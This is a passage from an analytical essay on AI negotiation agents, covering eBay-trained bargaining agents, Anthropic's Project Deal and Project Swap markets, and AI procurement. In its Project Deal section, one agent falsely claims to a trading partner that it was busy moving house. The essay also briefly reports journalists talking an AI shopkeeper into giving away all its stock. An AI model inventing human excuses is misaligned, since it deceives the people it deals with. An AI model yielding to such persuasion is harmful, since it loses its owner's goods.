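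Green and Plunkett decided against self-play because bargaining isn't zero-sum and an eBay seller may deal with several buyers. They acknowledge wanting an agent that would "exploit humans", though they also hoped to teach people to bargain better.

The original paper, *The Science of the Deal* (2022), reports that as a buyer, the agent opens lower than people do and bargains for longer. As a seller, it turns down most first offers, especially generous ones. A buyer who asks for only a small discount is probably willing to pay the list price, and learns from a refusal that the price is firm. Human buyers often respond by paying in full. In both roles, the agent completed more trades than people did, and at better prices. Most of the gain comes from simple tactics that a person could copy. The 2023 account describes the improvement as meaningful but gives no figure.

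The higher number of trades is surprising, because the tough dialogue agents in earlier sections lost deals with people. The buyer agent's persistence may explain part of the difference. An agent that opens low and then makes two more offers has more chances to reach an acceptable price than a person who gives up after one refusal. The simulated traders may also be more patient than real ones.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the simulation. Suppose a seller lists an item at $100, receives an offer of $90, and expects to get $60 on average from later buyers if this one leaves. (These are invented figures, and they ignore further haggling.) If the buyer returns and pays the full price with probability p, refusing earns

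100p + 60(1 − p),

which is more than 90 only if p is above 75%. If buyers return 80% of the time, refusing earns $92. If they return 70% of the time, it earns $88 and the seller should have accepted. For an offer of $70, refusing pays whenever p is above 25%. The tactic of refusing generous offers therefore needs an accurate prediction much more than the tactic of refusing low ones does.

### What the records leave out

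Traders on eBay can attach a message to an offer, but the data show only whether they did, not what they wrote. If friendly messages lead to acceptances and rude ones to refusals, the simulated seller will seem to accept or refuse the same price at random. An agent that trains with this seller can't learn what to write. It may also misjudge how price affects the seller's response, if buyers who write friendly messages tend to make higher offers.

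Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) studied how the content of messages relates to failed negotiations. Their text analysis, which they describe as purely descriptive, is consistent with earlier experiments in which justifying a price by pointing to costs helped and gushing messages could backfire.

The records also contain almost no foolish behaviour. People never offer $0, so a model fitted to their offers may predict almost any response to a $0 offer, including a sale. An agent that explores at random could find such an error and exploit it. Green and Plunkett avoided this by allowing only offers that were common in the data. Because each side can make at most three offers, the restriction kept most practice negotiations close to real ones.

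Training can penalize unusual actions, roughly as anchored self-play does in Diplomacy. Such penalties seem to work poorly in practice, reportedly because standard learning algorithms alternate between increasing reward and reducing the penalty. A newer alternative, offline reinforcement learning, needs no simulated trader during training. One network learns from the records how well each action tends to turn out, another learns which actions people usually take, and the agent picks the most promising of the usual actions.

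Even a perfect record of offers and messages wouldn't show whether an offer caused the outcome. *Study on successful negotiation on the Internet published* (2023), a notice from the German university Leuphana about research on eBay price negotiations, reports that lower offers lead to lower final prices and that offers at a simple fraction of the asking price, such as 50% or 75%, did particularly well. Sellers may find these fractions appealing, but buyers who offer exactly 75% may also choose different goods or be more serious about buying. If those differences explain the result, a buyer who merely copied the number would gain little.

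A live trial would resolve much of this uncertainty. Green and Plunkett's 2023 account doesn't describe one, so their results are evidence about traders who behave like the simulated ones. A trial could use the agent's tactics on a randomly chosen half of a few hundred real listings. That would be far too few listings to train an agent but might be enough to test whether refusing generous offers pays.

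### A classified market run by Claude

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in real goods that Anthropic ran in December 2025 for 69 employees in San Francisco, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers went into the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic does not describe the agents practicing against people or other agents beforehand.

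The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. This shows that agents can get from a short interview to a completed sale, at least among colleagues who volunteered and had spending money from their employer. Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market whose deals didn't count. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants didn't know about this comparison until the end. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus rather than Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

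| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

Each price difference is 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Some individual gaps were much larger. Opus sold one person's broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

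Unadjusted averages can exaggerate the effect. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated difference for the same item, probably because the two sets of deals involved different goods. Anthropic warns that even its adjusted estimates could be too high, since the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

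The number of deals is a poor measure of how well an agent served its owner. One agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned, and that counts as a completed deal. Anthropic had people's stated prices but didn't fully know how much they valued each item, so it couldn't calculate the surplus or tell how often a better trade was available.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. But only 28 participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred their results with Opus. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference in satisfaction.

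Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, which explained nearly all of the gap. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random while participants chose their own instructions. Those who asked for hard bargaining may have had different goods or limits. In the MIT competition, where entrants also chose their own wording, the warmth of a prompt was related to the results.

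### A more controlled sequel

Anthropic's Project Swap, published in September 2026, removed prices. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could compare their actual preferences with their agents' estimates of them.

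The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but guessing would give 50%. If an agent accepted any swap that its own ranking favoured, about four in ten swaps between randomly picked books would leave its owner with a book they like less, however well the agent haggled.

Anthropic likewise found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners. More bargaining practice through reinforcement learning wouldn't correct this, because it would only make an agent better at getting the books it wrongly predicts its owner wants. Experiments with Deal or No Deal can't reveal the problem, because the agent starts each game with the exact value of every item.

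The earlier finding that the model mattered more than the instructions comes from dozens of reruns of each trading floor. The researchers chose the instructions for these reruns, so the result avoids Project Deal's problem of self-selected instructions. It still depends on the range of models and instructions they tested. Comparing a strong model with a weak one, using two similar prompts for each, would almost inevitably show that the model mattered more. The reruns also had no real books at stake, since only the original trades determined who took home which book.

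Anthropic tested its own models in both projects and sells access to them, so it benefits from a finding that a better model gets a better deal. Random assignment in Project Deal makes the price differences more credible, but the company was still free to choose which models, goods and instructions to study. Both markets used only Claude models, and neither compared training methods, so they can't show whether self-play or imitating people would have produced better agents.

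Colleagues swapping books also have little reason to cheat. By contrast, PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. An agent with a firm minimum price would have resisted this, but Project Deal and Project Swap hardly tested for such weaknesses.

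How hard an agent should push for its owner is a separate question. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

### Supplier contracts

The stakes are higher in procurement, where companies buy goods and services from suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to conclude binding contracts, more than any human team could handle. This is evidence that large companies trust software with real agreements, but not that any particular training method produces better terms. The article's examples of successful tactics come from the MIT competition, not from real contracts.

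The savings reported for such systems can be misleading without the deal rate. If a company's agent contacts 1,000 suppliers with contracts of equal size, and 600 agree to cut their prices by an average of 3%, the company saves 3% on those 600 contracts but only 1.8% across all 1,000. Vendors of negotiation software have an incentive to advertise the higher figure.

What the 1.8% saving is compared with matters even more. If the company had nobody available to negotiate with these suppliers, the old prices would have continued, and the 1.8% measures the benefit of negotiating at all. A standard letter asking every supplier for 2% off would save just as much if nine in ten agreed. To measure the agent's skill, the company would have to assign suppliers at random to the agent, a person or a simple script. It would also have to follow the contracts for a few years, because a supplier that accepts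 a lower price may cut back on service or ask for more at the next renewal.

### When agents' deals become the records

Green and Plunkett fitted their simulated traders to people's behaviour. As agents take over part of the bargaining, a policy trained on those records will meet partners who behave differently. Return to the seller who refuses $90 for an item listed at $100. Suppose human buyers come back and pay in full 80% of the time, while buyers' agents have strict limits and do so only 20% of the time. If a share m of buyers use agents, the average is

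0.8(1 − m) + 0.2m = 0.8 − 0.6m.

This falls below the required 75% once m exceeds about 8%. With these invented numbers, a tactic that works on people becomes unprofitable while more than nine in ten buyers are still human, unless the seller can tell which buyers are using agents.

People may also adapt. If sellers routinely refuse generous first offers, buyers have a reason to open lower, and then an offer of $90 no longer means what it did in the old records. This is a version of the Lucas critique, the warning that patterns in past behaviour may break down once somebody bases a policy on them.

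New records can help only if they show whether each trader was a person or an agent. A model of human bargaining fitted to a mixture of the two might predict that every buyer returns 75% of the time, although none of them behaves that way. This is the same problem as the missing messages, except that here the records lack the trader's identity. Agents may be hard to identify afterwards because language models have learned to write like people. In Project Deal, one agent said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new place. Someone collecting examples later could easily mistake that conversation for human haggling.

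Bergemann et al. and Liao et al. have deliberately used agents' negotiations as training data. Their laboratory studies don't show what would happen in a market where each generation of agents learned from the previous generation's deals.

In theory, the effects could build up. Human traders keep splitting the difference partly because each side expects the other to do so. Agents that learn from one another's deals could settle on a different convention, as separate training runs did in Diplomacy, and people who still bargained for themselves would then have to adjust. No study described here has observed this in a real market.

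The growth of trade between agents is also a forecast. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a vast agent economy to emerge spontaneously and be closely connected to the human one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those involving people. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues that agents will help set prices and establish conventions, mostly in exchanges that no person sees.

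Marketplaces could make it much easier to study how bargaining changes as agents become common by recording whether a person or an agent made each offer, and which model the agent used. Researchers could then keep fitting models of human bargaining to people's offers, and check every few months whether an agent trained on older records still earns what the simulation predicted. Without those labels, researchers can safely treat records as human only if they date from before agents became common.
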